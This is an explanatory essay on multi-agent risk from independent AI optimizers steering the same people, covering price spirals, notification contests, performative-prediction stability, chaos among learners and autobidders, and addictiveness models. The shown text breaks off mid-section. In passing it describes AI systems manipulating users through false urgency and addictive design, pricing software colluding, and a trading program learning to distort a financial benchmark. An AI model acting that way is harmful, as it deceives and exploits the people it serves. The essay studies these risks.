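# What happens when several independent AI systems steer the same people

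## What it means for several AI systems to steer the same people

Companies use AI systems to choose which videos people see, set the prices they pay and answer their questions. Engineers usually build and test each system separately, using its own measure of success, such as hours watched or profit per visitor. But the same people use many of these systems in a day, so the systems affect one another, sometimes directly through posted prices and bids, and sometimes only through the people who use them. AI safety researchers treat this as part of multi-agent risk, which is harm that arises when several AI systems interact and that no single system would have caused alone.

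One of the simplest recorded cases comes from bookselling. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print text from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page daily and worked out how the sellers were setting their prices (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

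One full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of almost 27 percent. Applying two rounds to the prices on the day of discovery gives a figure within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw the next day. Eight more rounds come within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, on April 18. Then somebody noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. At one round a day, the climb from $134.97 to past $23 million takes 51 days, so the programs may well have run unwatched for weeks.

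Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere. Against a human seller who held at $100, profnath's program would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Against each other, the programs never settled, because each round of repricing multiplied both prices by about 1.268. Neither program learned from the results or had a price cap.

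*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a 2025 study by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov from the Fraunhofer institute for communication systems in Berlin, defines emergent behavior as behavior that arises from the interaction of components and can't be deduced from the individual components. The fly book's price spiral fits this definition in a modest sense. Foreseeing it required only one multiplication, but also knowledge of both pricing rules, which rivals rarely have in practice.

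### One person's day

Modern cases involve more systems and less transparent rules. On Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app with over a billion users, software called STEPS decides whether to send a notification and when to run itself again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* that its target is the number of days people use the app, minus a weighted penalty when they switch notifications off. In a test on live users, it raised active days by 0.2843 percent and cut the rate at which people switched notifications off by 1.9089 percent. The same person may also get messages from food delivery and shopping apps, which tune their own. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) names false urgency as a main danger in food delivery messages and manipulative design as a main danger in shopping messages. Notifications from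 different apps add up, and participants in a study by Hippolyte Fournier, a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, received more than 100 a day on average.

On the train our person opens a feed. X released its ranking code in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, it orders posts by predicted engagement, using a design ported from the language model Grok-1. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the formula included in an earlier release, from when the company was still Twitter. That formula estimates the probability of each kind of reaction to a post, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. An automatic auction selected the advertisement that appears between the posts. At lunch the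 person looks at a pair of shoes, and the retailer's software has changed the price since yesterday. In the evening a chat assistant recommends which pair to buy. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo and Ferragina, 2024) sorts research on such systems into four settings, all of which are part of an ordinary day: social media, online retail, city navigation and generative AI.

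An *optimizer* is a system that repeatedly adjusts its actions to raise a measured score, such as watch time, sales or profit. The fly-book programs barely qualify, since they followed fixed multipliers. *Steering* is changing what people attend to, believe, buy or do by choosing what to show, tell or charge them. A *channel* is a route by which an optimizer reaches people, such as a feed, an advertisement, a notification, a price or a conversation. *Overlap* is the degree to which different optimizers act on the same people's limited time, money or beliefs. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *From apps to AI search* (2025) that UK adults spend an average of four and a half hours a day online and use 41 smartphone apps a month. All of those apps draw on the same few hours. The systems behind the advertisement, the shoe price and the assistant's answer overlap even more, because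 they all act on a single purchase.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) also offers a formal measure of how much a firm can steer people. It compares what each person does when the firm changes its algorithm with what that person would have done otherwise, and averages the difference over everyone. The firm's power is the largest average it could produce with any change open to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a firm whose published traffic forecasts shift the traffic. In the simple model in *Performative Power*, a monopoly has the most power, personalization increases it, and competition and outside options reduce it. This counts against the crudest worry, that more optimizers always mean more steering. But the measure covers only one firm at a time. Several weak pushes in the same direction may move people as far as one strong push,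 and measuring each firm separately would not show this.

Optimizers are *independent* when they have separate owners and separate goals, and the owners have no agreement with each other. Many familiar systems don't meet this definition. YouTube and Google Search optimize for different scores, but Alphabet owns both and could retune them at any time. Ofcom found that more than half of the time people in Britain spend online goes to services owned by Alphabet and Meta.

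Systems that pass the test often still have much in common. Eisen learned in 2011 that several companies already sold pricing software to Amazon's retailers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that because large models are expensive to train, many AI agents with different owners will run on a few similar base models with overlapping training data. These agents would then tend to have the same faults, and they might share habits too. Two shops that rent the same pricing engine can change their prices together even if their owners never communicate.

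### The feedback loop, and a second optimizer in it

A feed's ranker, the algorithm that chooses and orders its posts, shows a person a clip, which they watch or skip. Engineers next train the ranker on data that includes a record of that choice, and the retrained ranker picks the next clip. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) treats this loop as the object of study because both the person and the software change from one turn to the next. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions come to dominate the recorded choices because they are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person.

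A feedback loop between one AI system and the people it steers can go wrong without any other system involved. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sent police each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found more crime where they went, their reports became the program's next data, and the resulting map of crime drifted away from the historical one. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) found that the range of products bought by all customers of a simulated online shop narrowed, and narrowed further as more of them used the recommender. So a strange pattern on one platform, even a very large one, is not in itself evidence that several AI systems are interacting.

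When a second system is steering the same person, the first system's data no longer show responses to it alone. Suppose a video app sends a notification at nine and a game sends one at five past, and the person opens the game. The video app records a failure, which its next round of training may attribute to the hour or the wording instead of the game. When several systems are learning, it is hard to tell whose action caused an outcome, which Hammond and colleagues call the problem of credit assignment. The game's software is also retraining, so last week's data describe a competitor that has since changed. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, settles on the best policy under modest conditions when it learns alone, but several systems using it on each other can cycle without ever settling.

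Ordinary product tests miss most of this. In an A/B test, a firm gives the new version to some users and the old one to others, then compares the two groups. ByteDance can learn from such a test that STEPS raises active days on Douyin, but not how rival apps will retune their notifications once everybody has the new version, or whether the extra minutes came from time on rival apps or from sleep.

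In road traffic, people have felt the combined effect directly. Pedreschi and colleagues write that in 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. The diversion made sense for each driver. However, Google owns Waze, so the three apps had only two owners, and a single app with all those drivers might have jammed the town just as badly. Leonia is therefore better evidence for the effects of overlapping recommendations than for any effect specific to rival systems.

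### Nash equilibrium

Describing rivalry requires a tool from game theory. In this example, two apps have the same users, and each can send one or three notifications an evening. The invented figures are minutes of use per person, with app A's listed first.

| | B sends one | B sends three |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends one** | 30, 30 | 15, 40 |
| **A sends three** | 40, 15 | 25, 25 |

If B sends one, A gets 40 minutes by sending three and only 30 by sending one. If B sends three, A gets 25 minutes by sending three and 15 by sending one. A does better by sending three either way, and B is in the same position. So both send three and get 25 minutes each, less than the 30 they would each get if both sent one, perhaps because tired users mute them both. Both sending three is a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Both sending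 one is not an equilibrium, because either app could gain ten minutes by switching to three.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in the table, as it is here. Some games have several equilibria, and learning software is not guaranteed to reach any of them. Repetition may also make restraint the better strategy. When two apps compete every evening, extra notifications from one tonight can lead the other to send more tomorrow.

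The same table describes two sellers setting prices if "one notification" stands for a high price, "three" for a low price, and the minutes for profit. Mutual restraint then means that customers overpay. Users might be glad if the two apps settled in the top left corner, but shoppers would not be glad if the two sellers did. Whether cooperation between optimizers is welcome depends on how it affects people whose interests are not shown in the table.

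### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues base their classification of failures on that difference. *Miscoordination* occurs when systems share a goal but fail to act together. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules, one on the American practice of pulling right for an ambulance and the other on a convention from India of pulling left. Together, the copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Competing firms seldom have exactly the same goal, so miscoordination is probably the rarest of the three failures when AI systems steer people.

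*Conflict*, in their broad sense, is any outcome among parties with partly different goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. The notification contest fits this definition. They also cite tests in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource only 54 percent of the time. Attention resembles a shared pasture in some respects, since each app keeps the whole gain from one more notification but shares the harm from the resulting fatigue with the other apps.

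*Collusion* is cooperation among parties, such as sellers, when outsiders need them to compete. The word usually implies secrecy and intent. Hammond and colleagues doubt that either idea carries over neatly to AI systems, because pricing software may arrive at high prices merely because they are profitable, and it is hard to say what would count as communication between two programs. They mention the fly book in a footnote to this discussion. They later call it a feedback loop, which fits better because neither seller can have gained much from a book priced at $23 million.

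Besides the three failures, the paper lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely whatever the parties' goals. Four matter most for steering. Destabilising dynamics are the spirals and cycles that arise when systems adapt to one another. Information asymmetries give firms a reason to hide information and mislead. In one experiment the paper cites, a trading program trained only for profit learned to distort a financial benchmark. Network effects include the shared base models already described. Selection pressures work more slowly. Firms keep the software that scores well against rivals and discard the rest, so a restrained notifier may disappear even if nobody decided against restraint.

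When the Cooperative AI Foundation published the classification in February 2025, it said in *New Report* that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Ten months later, Darius and colleagues wrote that research on the subject was still at its beginning. They worked largely from constructed scenarios, one about a power grid and one about social welfare.

### Why market records, and what they correspond to

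The firmest evidence on interacting algorithms comes from trading, pricing and advertising auctions, largely because those leave usable records. Investigators reconstructed the 2010 flash crash, a plunge in American share prices that lasted minutes, from logs of orders and trades. Eisen worked out two firms' pricing rules to several digits from a public web page. But no public page lists what two feeds showed the same person on the same evening. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that platforms own those data and seldom release them. The data that researchers do obtain typically record what users chose, but not what the recommender had just offered them.

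Applying market findings to attention means treating attention as the scarce good. The three parties in *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) are a person with a limited supply of attention, an "advocate", such as an advertiser, who wants some of it, and a platform that orders what the person sees. The paper weights each item by its position, and advocates compete for the top places. Under one common formula, the item in place n counts for 1/log₂(n + 1), so the third item has half the weight of the first and the seventh has a third.

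The counterpart of a trade is then a single act of attention, such as opening a notification or watching a clip, for which the person gives up time. Price is harder to match. In a market, the price determines who gets the scarce good and is also what the buyer gives up. In a feed, these two roles are separate. The engagement score determines which post takes the top place, while the person gives up time, including time spent on the advertising bundled with the content. Wojtowicz and colleagues call that bundle an "attentional bargain". Only the advertising auction has a price in money, and the person whose attention is for sale never sees it.

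The exchange is the place where rival offers meet. Within one app, it is the ranker and the advertising auction. Between apps, it is the phone's lock screen and, beyond that, the person's free time in the evening, which has no operator to log the offers or halt the bidding.

The comparison with markets is weakest where competition changes the thing competed for. A share certificate is unchanged after a day of frantic trading, but a person who has watched clips for an hour may want different things afterwards, and every other optimizer then deals with that changed person. Trading records can hardly contain such an effect. Attention also has no equivalent of an obviously wrong price. Anyone could tell that $23 million was too much for a book about flies, but nobody has established how many notifications or minutes would be equally absurd.

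## Mathematical models of stability when several learners act on one population

An optimizer that steers people also changes the data it learns from next. Computer scientists study this as *performative prediction*, in which deploying a predictive model changes the behavior it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to "performative utterances" such as "I apologize", which carry out an act by naming it. Traffic forecasts can defeat themselves when too many drivers take the road predicted to be fastest. The survey also describes a bank's model whose forecasts can fulfill themselves. When the model predicts that a customer will default, the bank charges that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts matters a great deal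 once several systems are learning at the same time.

Firms usually respond to changed data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces. A stable model need not be optimal, and sometimes no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper that founded the field. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is above one half, the outcome is 0, and otherwise it is 1. A learner that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

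Retraining can be unstable even with one learner. The classic guarantee that each round of retraining brings a single learner closer to the stable model requires εβ/γ to be below 1. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β measures how sharply the slope of the learner's error can change, and γ measures how clearly the data single out one best model.

When several learners act on one population, their effects on people's responses add up. Suppose they all make the same prediction, and people's response falls by L units for each unit the prediction rises. Each round of full retraining then multiplies the prediction's error by −L. With L = 4, an error of 1 becomes −4 and then 16. If the learners move only a fraction s of the way to the newly fitted answer, the multiplier is 1 − s(1 + L). With L still at 4, the error halves and changes sign each round at s = 0.3, but grows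 by half and changes sign at s = 0.5. The predictions settle only if s is below 2/(1 + L), so the learners must take smaller steps when their joint influence is larger.

When predictions are self-fulfilling, smaller steps can slow a runaway but not stop it. If the response *rises* by L for every unit of prediction, the multiplier becomes 1 + s(L − 1), where s is the step size. This exceeds 1 for any positive s once L is above 1.

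### Many learners and one outcome

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyzes the self-defeating case for n learners, in which the more weight the learners together put on a feature, the less that feature raises the outcome. Each learner predicts the same outcome from the same features. Learner i has an influence parameter λᵢ, and the sum of these parameters is the *collective influence*, L. The paper's example is hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast, with λᵢ standing for a fund's capital. An equivalent in steering is the use of urgent wording. If many apps learn that it gets messages opened and all of them use it, people stop responding to it.

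In the model, every learner divides a total weight of 1 among the features. In each round, it multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, which is larger for features whose weight it should have raised, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The *learning rate*, η, sets how far the weights move in response to new data.

Two theorems describe what happens next. The first holds the number of learners and their influence fixed. Piliouras and Yu prove that there is a positive learning rate below which all the models converge to the stable point, which in this setting is also the optimal one. The learners may start anywhere that gives each feature some weight, and their rates may differ within a bounded ratio. The theorem also has technical conditions, chiefly that no feature duplicates the others and that resting points are isolated.

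The other theorem instead fixes the learning rate, however small. With two features and a common learning rate, the system shows *Li-Yorke chaos* once collective influence exceeds a certain level. In a chaotic system, the rules are fixed, but tiny initial differences grow until long-run prediction fails. Li-Yorke chaos specifically requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. The system also has cycles of every possible length.

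The theorems are compatible because the safe learning rate depends on L. A rate slow enough for five firms may be too fast for fifty, even if none of the fifty has changed anything. Piliouras and Yu call the critical level a carrying capacity, a term from ecology.

However, a system can be chaotic in the Li-Yorke sense even when nearly every starting point leads to an ordinary repeating cycle. The erratic trajectories can all begin in a set of measure zero, which a random starting point will almost surely miss. The theorem therefore shows that some starting points do not lead to convergence, but finding the typical behavior requires computing it.

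### Ten learners settle and eleven do not

Piliouras and Yu's own numerical example is simple enough to follow by hand. It has two independent features with variances 3 and 7. Let p be the weight on the first, which leaves 1 − p for the second. If all learners start alike, they stay alike, and one equation describes them all:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) exp(α(p − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + L).

The resting point is p = 0.7, where 3p = 7(1 − p), so the exponential equals 1 and p′ = p. L and η affect whether the learners can reach this point, but not where it is.

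Stability is easiest to see in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ and taking logarithms shows that each round subtracts α(p − 0.7) from the log-odds. Now let p be 0.7 + d for a small d. Near 0.7, a change of d in p changes the log-odds by d/(0.7 × 0.3), or d/0.21. After one round the displacement in log-odds is d/0.21 − αd. Converting back by multiplying by 0.21 gives

d′ = (1 − 0.21α) d.

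The displacement shrinks only if 1 − 0.21α lies between −1 and 1. Since α is positive, it must be below 2/0.21, about 9.52.

At η = 0.05, α is 1 + L, so the learners settle while L is below about 8.52. If each learner has an influence of 0.8, ten learners have L = 8 and α = 9, and the multiplier is −0.89. They overshoot each round, but by 11 percent less than the round before, so they settle. Eleven learners have L = 8.8 and α = 9.8, and the multiplier is about −1.06. Small errors then grow, but not forever, because the weights must stay between 0 and 1. The eleven learners' weights end up alternating between roughly 0.60 and 0.80, as each learner corrects for what all of them did in the round before.

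Two-step alternation is still perfectly predictable. Chaos comes later. Piliouras and Yu's simulation at L = 14 and the same learning rate, which makes α equal to 15, shows erratic movement with no visible pattern. It persists when the learners estimate their errors from small noisy samples, and the size of their prediction errors is erratic too. Iterating the equation from two nearly equal starting weights shows how prediction fails:

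| Round | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Halving the learning rate to 0.025 roughly doubles the limit on L. The learners then settle while L is below about 18, which allows at most twenty-two of them. Each firm could in principle keep the system stable by learning more slowly as L grows. But L includes the other firms' influence, and a firm that slows down alone gives up speed for a benefit it shares with all its rivals.

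The chaos proof applies only to identical learners that start from the same weights and use the same learning rate, whereas real rivals update at different times and with different methods. It covers only one update rule and one kind of response, in which outcomes move against the joint prediction in exact proportion. A dominant platform acting alone could also cross the threshold for chaos. The equation contains only L, so one learner with an influence of 14 behaves exactly like fourteen learners with an influence of 1 each. The number of firms does affect who can foresee the problem, because a single dominant firm at least knows its own influence.

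### Who affects whom

Adding up influence works in that model because every learner affects every other one equally. In practice, a food delivery app's messages may affect a shopping app a little and a bank's credit model not at all. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) replaces the sum with a table called the reflexivity matrix. Each entry records how far one learner's new model can move another learner's best model. The matrix's *spectral radius* is the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance per round in the long run. If it is below 1, repeated full retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium from any starting point.

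Stability can depend more on how the learners' effects are arranged than on their total. In the simplest setting, each learner's best model is a weighted sum of the learners' current models. If nine learners form a ring and each affects only the next, with strength 0.5, a disturbance halves at every step, so the radius is 0.5 and the learners settle. Three learners that each affect themselves and the other two also have nine effects of strength 0.5, but if all three models are off by 1, each learner's next model is off by 1.5, and the errors grow. An older test that combines the effects into one number gives 1.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the stable network from the unstable one.

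For radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems in which every learning method incurs mounting losses if each learner sees only its own data. Each system has two possible equilibria far apart, and learners cannot tell from the data quickly enough which is the true one, even if they pool it. But these systems are constructed to be hard, and others with a radius above 1 may be learnable. The matrix also records the size of each effect but not its sign, so it does not distinguish self-defeating from self-fulfilling feedback. A radius above 1 therefore removes the guarantee of stability without showing that the system is unstable.

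Even when the spectral radius is below 1, a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades. The paper proposes a form of damping that penalizes each learner for moving away from a fixed reference model. This shrinks the entries in the matrix and can bring the radius back below 1, though it generally also changes where the learners end up. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reaches the related result that retraining under strong feedback can converge with suitable normalization or regularization if even a small part of the signal does not depend on the deployed model.

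### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo prove the most general reassuring result, but for a looser meaning of "stable". They consider *no-regret* learners, whose average error approaches that of the best single model they could have chosen in hindsight. Many standard training methods have this property. For any such learner, the mixture formed by drawing at random from all the models it has deployed so far is performatively stable to within an error that shrinks over time. The result requires no assumption about how people respond, and it extends to several players, such as advertising platforms competing for attention.

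In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, if the learner retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest, its prediction approaches one half and the mixture of its predictions becomes stable. But people's outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0, because each prediction still falls on one side of the cutoff or the other.

The two sides of the dispute over chaos assume different learning rates. Piliouras and Yu hold the rate fixed, while the gradient descent methods in Farina and Perdomo's proofs take smaller and smaller steps as data accumulate. Shrinking steps are reasonable if the population changes only in response to the learners. A firm whose customers' tastes drift, or whose rivals keep launching products, has reason to keep its rate up, and the chaos theorem then still applies. And if stability means only that no fixed model would have done better on average, a firm can be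 stable while the messages, prices or posts that people see keep swinging.

### Cycles and chaos among autobidders

Advertising auctions are a more concrete case, because the rules of interaction are known. An *autobidder* is software that bids for an advertiser who sets only a goal, a budget or a required return. For example, the advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible while spending at most $2 on advertising per sale. Autobidders commonly estimate what each advertising slot is worth and bid that value times a single number, the bid multiplier. The software raises the multiplier to win more slots when it is beating the required return, and lowers it when it is paying too much. In a second-price auction the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so raising one advertiser's multiplier can raise another's costs.

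Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) studied how such bidders affect one another when values and goals never change, in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*. They prove that with two bidders and many small items, the multipliers always settle as long as they stay bounded, though where they settle can depend on where they start. In one example, each bidder values its favorite item at 2 and the other item at 1. The balanced state, with both multipliers at 2, is unstable, and a slight push leaves one multiplier at 2 and the other at 1.

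Three bidders can cycle when they are arranged in a ring, with each one mainly setting the price that the next one pays. When bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2's costs rise and bidder 2 cuts back. Bidder 3's costs then fall, so it raises its multiplier, which raises bidder 1's costs and makes bidder 1 cut back. The initial increase has returned to bidder 1 as a decrease, and the cycle starts again. In a ring of four, an increase returns as a further increase, so the change reinforces itself. The simulated ring of four therefore settles into one of two stable states, with every other bidder's multiplier high and the rest low, while the ring of five oscillates like the ring of three. Nine bidders in three linked rings produced *quasi-periodic* motion, which is orderly but never exactly repeats because it combines oscillations whose periods have no common multiple.

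Stability also depends on the auction format. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, all multipliers converge to 1 regardless of market structure. One simulated market that mixed first-price and second-price rules stabilized once the weight on the second-price rule fell below about 85 percent. But using one multiplier for all bids may be a poor strategy in first-price auctions, so advertisers might not stick to the behavior that makes the market stable.

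Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) went further in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, showing that the multipliers can behave chaotically. One of their arguments uses continuous time, in which the multipliers change smoothly, so the chaos cannot be caused by the step size. They prove that suitably designed auctions can imitate a broad class of physical systems to any chosen accuracy, including Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit famous for its chaotic voltages. Because the imitation is approximate, they also checked numerically that the chaos survives. Nearby trajectories separated at a rate of about 0.142 per unit of time, so a small error grows nearly threefold every seven units.

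Their other route uses discrete updates and needs only two bidders and two items. Each bidder values its favorite item at v and the other at 1. If both start with the same multiplier m, the next one is m × exp(η(v − m)), which biologists know as the Ricker model of fish populations. The resting point is m = v, and the same kind of calculation as before shows that it is stable while ηv is below 2. For v = 2 the limit is η = 1. At η = 1.0986, the natural logarithm of 3, the multiplier can jump between 1 and 3 forever. The paper proves that Li-Yorke chaos occurs from η = 1.61 upward. As with Piliouras and Yu's learners, rivalry can cause instability but isn't necessary for it, since even one autobidder can behave chaotically if the auction has reserve prices, which are minimum prices set by the seller.

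These proofs show what can happen, but some of the constructions are more fragile than others. The chaos with two bidders disappears if the software never lets its multiplier fall below 1, and the bidders then alternate between two values. That rule is sensible because bidding under an item's value gains nothing here. The Chua construction keeps multipliers above 1, but it relies on a carefully arranged set of items and reserve prices that nobody has reported finding in a real market. The field studies discussed later examine whether actual bidding software cycles or settles.

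Unstable bids also do not necessarily ruin the market. Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier proofs by Gaitonde, Lucier and their co-authors that closely related bidding rules achieve at least half of the best possible total value, even if the bids never converge. This measure counts each advertiser's value only up to what that advertiser could pay. In the chaotic example with two bidders, average value and revenue matched those of the stable regime, but in the chaotic example with one bidder, both were well below those levels. The guarantee matters, but half is a low floor, and it covers value to advertisers and does not measure effects on the people who see the advertisements.

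### When rivals divide the population

In all these models, the learners must act on the same people or the same auctions. Outcomes look more stable when people can choose which system to use. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulated predictors that compete for users. Each predictor starts with a small random sample from the same population. Users then arrive one at a time, each picks a predictor, and only that predictor gets the user's data. A parameter sets how well users can tell which predictor is right for them. When it is 0, they choose at random, and when it is 2, they are about seven times as likely to pick a correct predictor as an incorrect one.

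As users got better at choosing accurate predictors, the predictors specialized, though nobody had designed them to. A predictor that happened to start slightly better for one group attracted more of that group, learned more about it and improved further. When four neural networks competed to classify five hand postures, each came to do well on one or two and poorly on the rest. Among eight predictors trained on census records, one came to favor men and another women. Each predictor also became less accurate on the population as a whole than it would have been without competition.

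The results for users were mixed because a single predictor gave them no choice, but when there were too many, each predictor had too little data to predict anything well. In one set of simulations on the posture data, users got the most accurate predictions with sixteen competing predictors.

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by treating user groups and learners as one system. Groups gradually shift toward the learners that serve them best, and learners retrain on the users they attract. In its simulations, three learners that began with nearly equal shares of every group ended up dividing the market. When the researchers split one learner into two identical copies with half the users each, a slight nudge made the copies specialize. In *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, Curmei (2024)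 states more generally that segmentation is the only stable outcome for this broad class of gradual improvements when there are several learners. Curmei sees a benefit in segmentation because groups that a single model would serve badly can find a learner that fits them.

These models settle while the others cycle partly because improvement on one side doesn't undo improvement on the other. A user who switches learners lowers her own error, and a learner that retrains lowers the error of its current users. In the model of Piliouras and Yu, by contrast, each learner's correction spoils the data for all the others. Segmentation also contributes to stability, because once each group has its own learner, the learners seldom act on the same people.

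That limits where the stability result applies. Curmei's example is a choice among music services, and many people pay for only one. But people don't choose between a video feed, a shoe shop and a chat assistant, and someone who uses all three in an evening is exposed to all three. Segmentation is a plausible outcome for close substitutes, but the models with a shared population better describe systems that reach the same person through different channels.

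A division of the population can also harm the people in it. Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, simulated two recommenders that try to shift a population's tastes in opposite directions, while users drift toward the recommender whose suggestions they like. Depending on how much each type of user liked each item, the runs ended in one of two ways. Either one recommender dominated among all users, or each dominated among its own type, which the authors call a polarized population. These are preliminary simulations with two items and two types of user. (Models of persuasion and addictiveness, in which firms choose their tactics strategically, are the subject of the next section.)

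### Telling the regimes apart

An investigator would first need to know the direction of the feedback to place a real system among these regimes: whether an appeal becomes less effective as more firms use it, or people get used to it and respond more. One firm could estimate its own part of the feedback by giving a new model to some whole cities and not others, retraining separately on each set of cities, and comparing the results. Randomizing by city instead of by person captures the population's response, but not the rivals' response unless they retrain by city as well.

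Slower recovery from small shocks, with overshoots in alternate directions, would be a sign that the system is approaching the threshold, at least where feedback is self-defeating. In the worked example with η = 0.05 and an influence of 0.8 per learner, five learners remove about 95 percent of a small displacement in one round. Ten learners take about six rounds to remove half of it, overshooting each time. Investigators could look for this pattern after an outage, or after a platform undoes a faulty update.

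Estimating the whole network is harder. Mahrous and Di Pietro stress that each entry in the reflexivity matrix is counterfactual. It describes how one firm's best model *would* change if another firm deployed something different. Two firms' models may also move together because a holiday or news event affected both. To separate one firm's influence on another from the effects of shared events, researchers need to make deliberate changes at one firm, measure the results at the other, and know the date of every update. A single firm's history is a poor substitute. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* derives limits on what can be identified from a retraining trajectory, even with one learner.

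If the population were instead splitting into segments, each system would predict well for its own users and worse for everyone else, and the groups of users would overlap less each year. To check, someone would have to test each firm's model on the other firms' customers.

Chaos would be the hardest to confirm. An erratic series of bids or message counts looks much like one driven by random outside events, and a firm's average results may look healthy throughout. The cleanest test is to restart the same system from two almost identical states and see whether the runs separate, as they did in the table above. No one can rerun a real population, so the test would need a simulation built from all the firms' update rules and logs. A simpler step, which Mahrous and Di Pietro leave to future work, is to check whether estimates of the spectral radius predict observed instability.

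## Game-theory models of rivals competing for attention and belief

The learners in the previous section follow fixed update rules and react only to data. A company designing a feed or an assistant can also predict how users will respond and what its rivals will do, and choose its tactics accordingly. Economists analyze such choices by looking for Nash equilibria, and they have used this method to study whether competition between firms protects users.

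Competition is usually expected to help users because an unhappy user can leave, which a monopolist's user can't. Models of competition for attention show that rivalry can instead make services worse, while models of competition to inform show that several self-interested advisers can serve a person almost as well as one faithful adviser. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the rivals want and what they can do to the user.

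### Addictiveness

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models one user and several free platforms that earn money from her time. Each platform first chooses how addictive to be. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among the ones she joined.

Ichihashi and Kim define a more addictive platform as one that gives the user less value for any given amount of time but raises the value of spending a little more time there. Their examples of addictive features include infinite scrolling, intrusive notifications and loot boxes (random prizes in video games). The user would rather join less addictive platforms, but once she has joined several, she spends more time on the more addictive ones.

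One model uses habit to explain how a service can become both less valuable and harder to put down. After some early use, a person compares each session with what she is used to. A more addictive service raises that reference level, so she needs more time on it to get the same satisfaction. The model assumes she is farsighted when deciding whether to join but shortsighted when deciding how long to stay. It therefore suits people who know that an app will draw them in and may avoid it for that reason, but not people who can join and then use it with restraint.

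Competition pushes addictiveness both down and up. Users with alternatives lose less by refusing to join a platform, so each platform must stay good enough to be worth joining. But a platform with rivals can also take users' time from them by becoming more addictive, a motive that a monopolist lacks. Taking rivals' time matters most when attention is scarce, meaning that users would spend all their available time on the platforms anyway. Addictive features then only change how users divide that time.

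### Two platforms and two hours

Suppose a user who spends a hours on a platform with addictiveness d gets a benefit of u(a, d) = 1 − e^−(a−d). She has two hours and gives up nothing by spending them there. A single platform gets both hours even at d = 0. It gains nothing by being more addictive, so it sets d = 0, and the user gets 1 − e^−2, or about 0.86.

If two platforms both choose d = 0, the user spends an hour on each and gets 2(1 − e^−1), or about 1.26. But this is not an equilibrium. She divides her time so that one more minute is worth the same on either platform, which here means that a − d is equal on both. If one platform raises its d to 0.2, it gets 1.1 hours and its rival gets 0.9. Her total falls to 1.19, but she keeps both platforms because dropping the more addictive one would leave her with only 0.86. The rival has the same reason to raise its own d.

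The escalation stops when the user is indifferent between keeping both platforms and dropping one:

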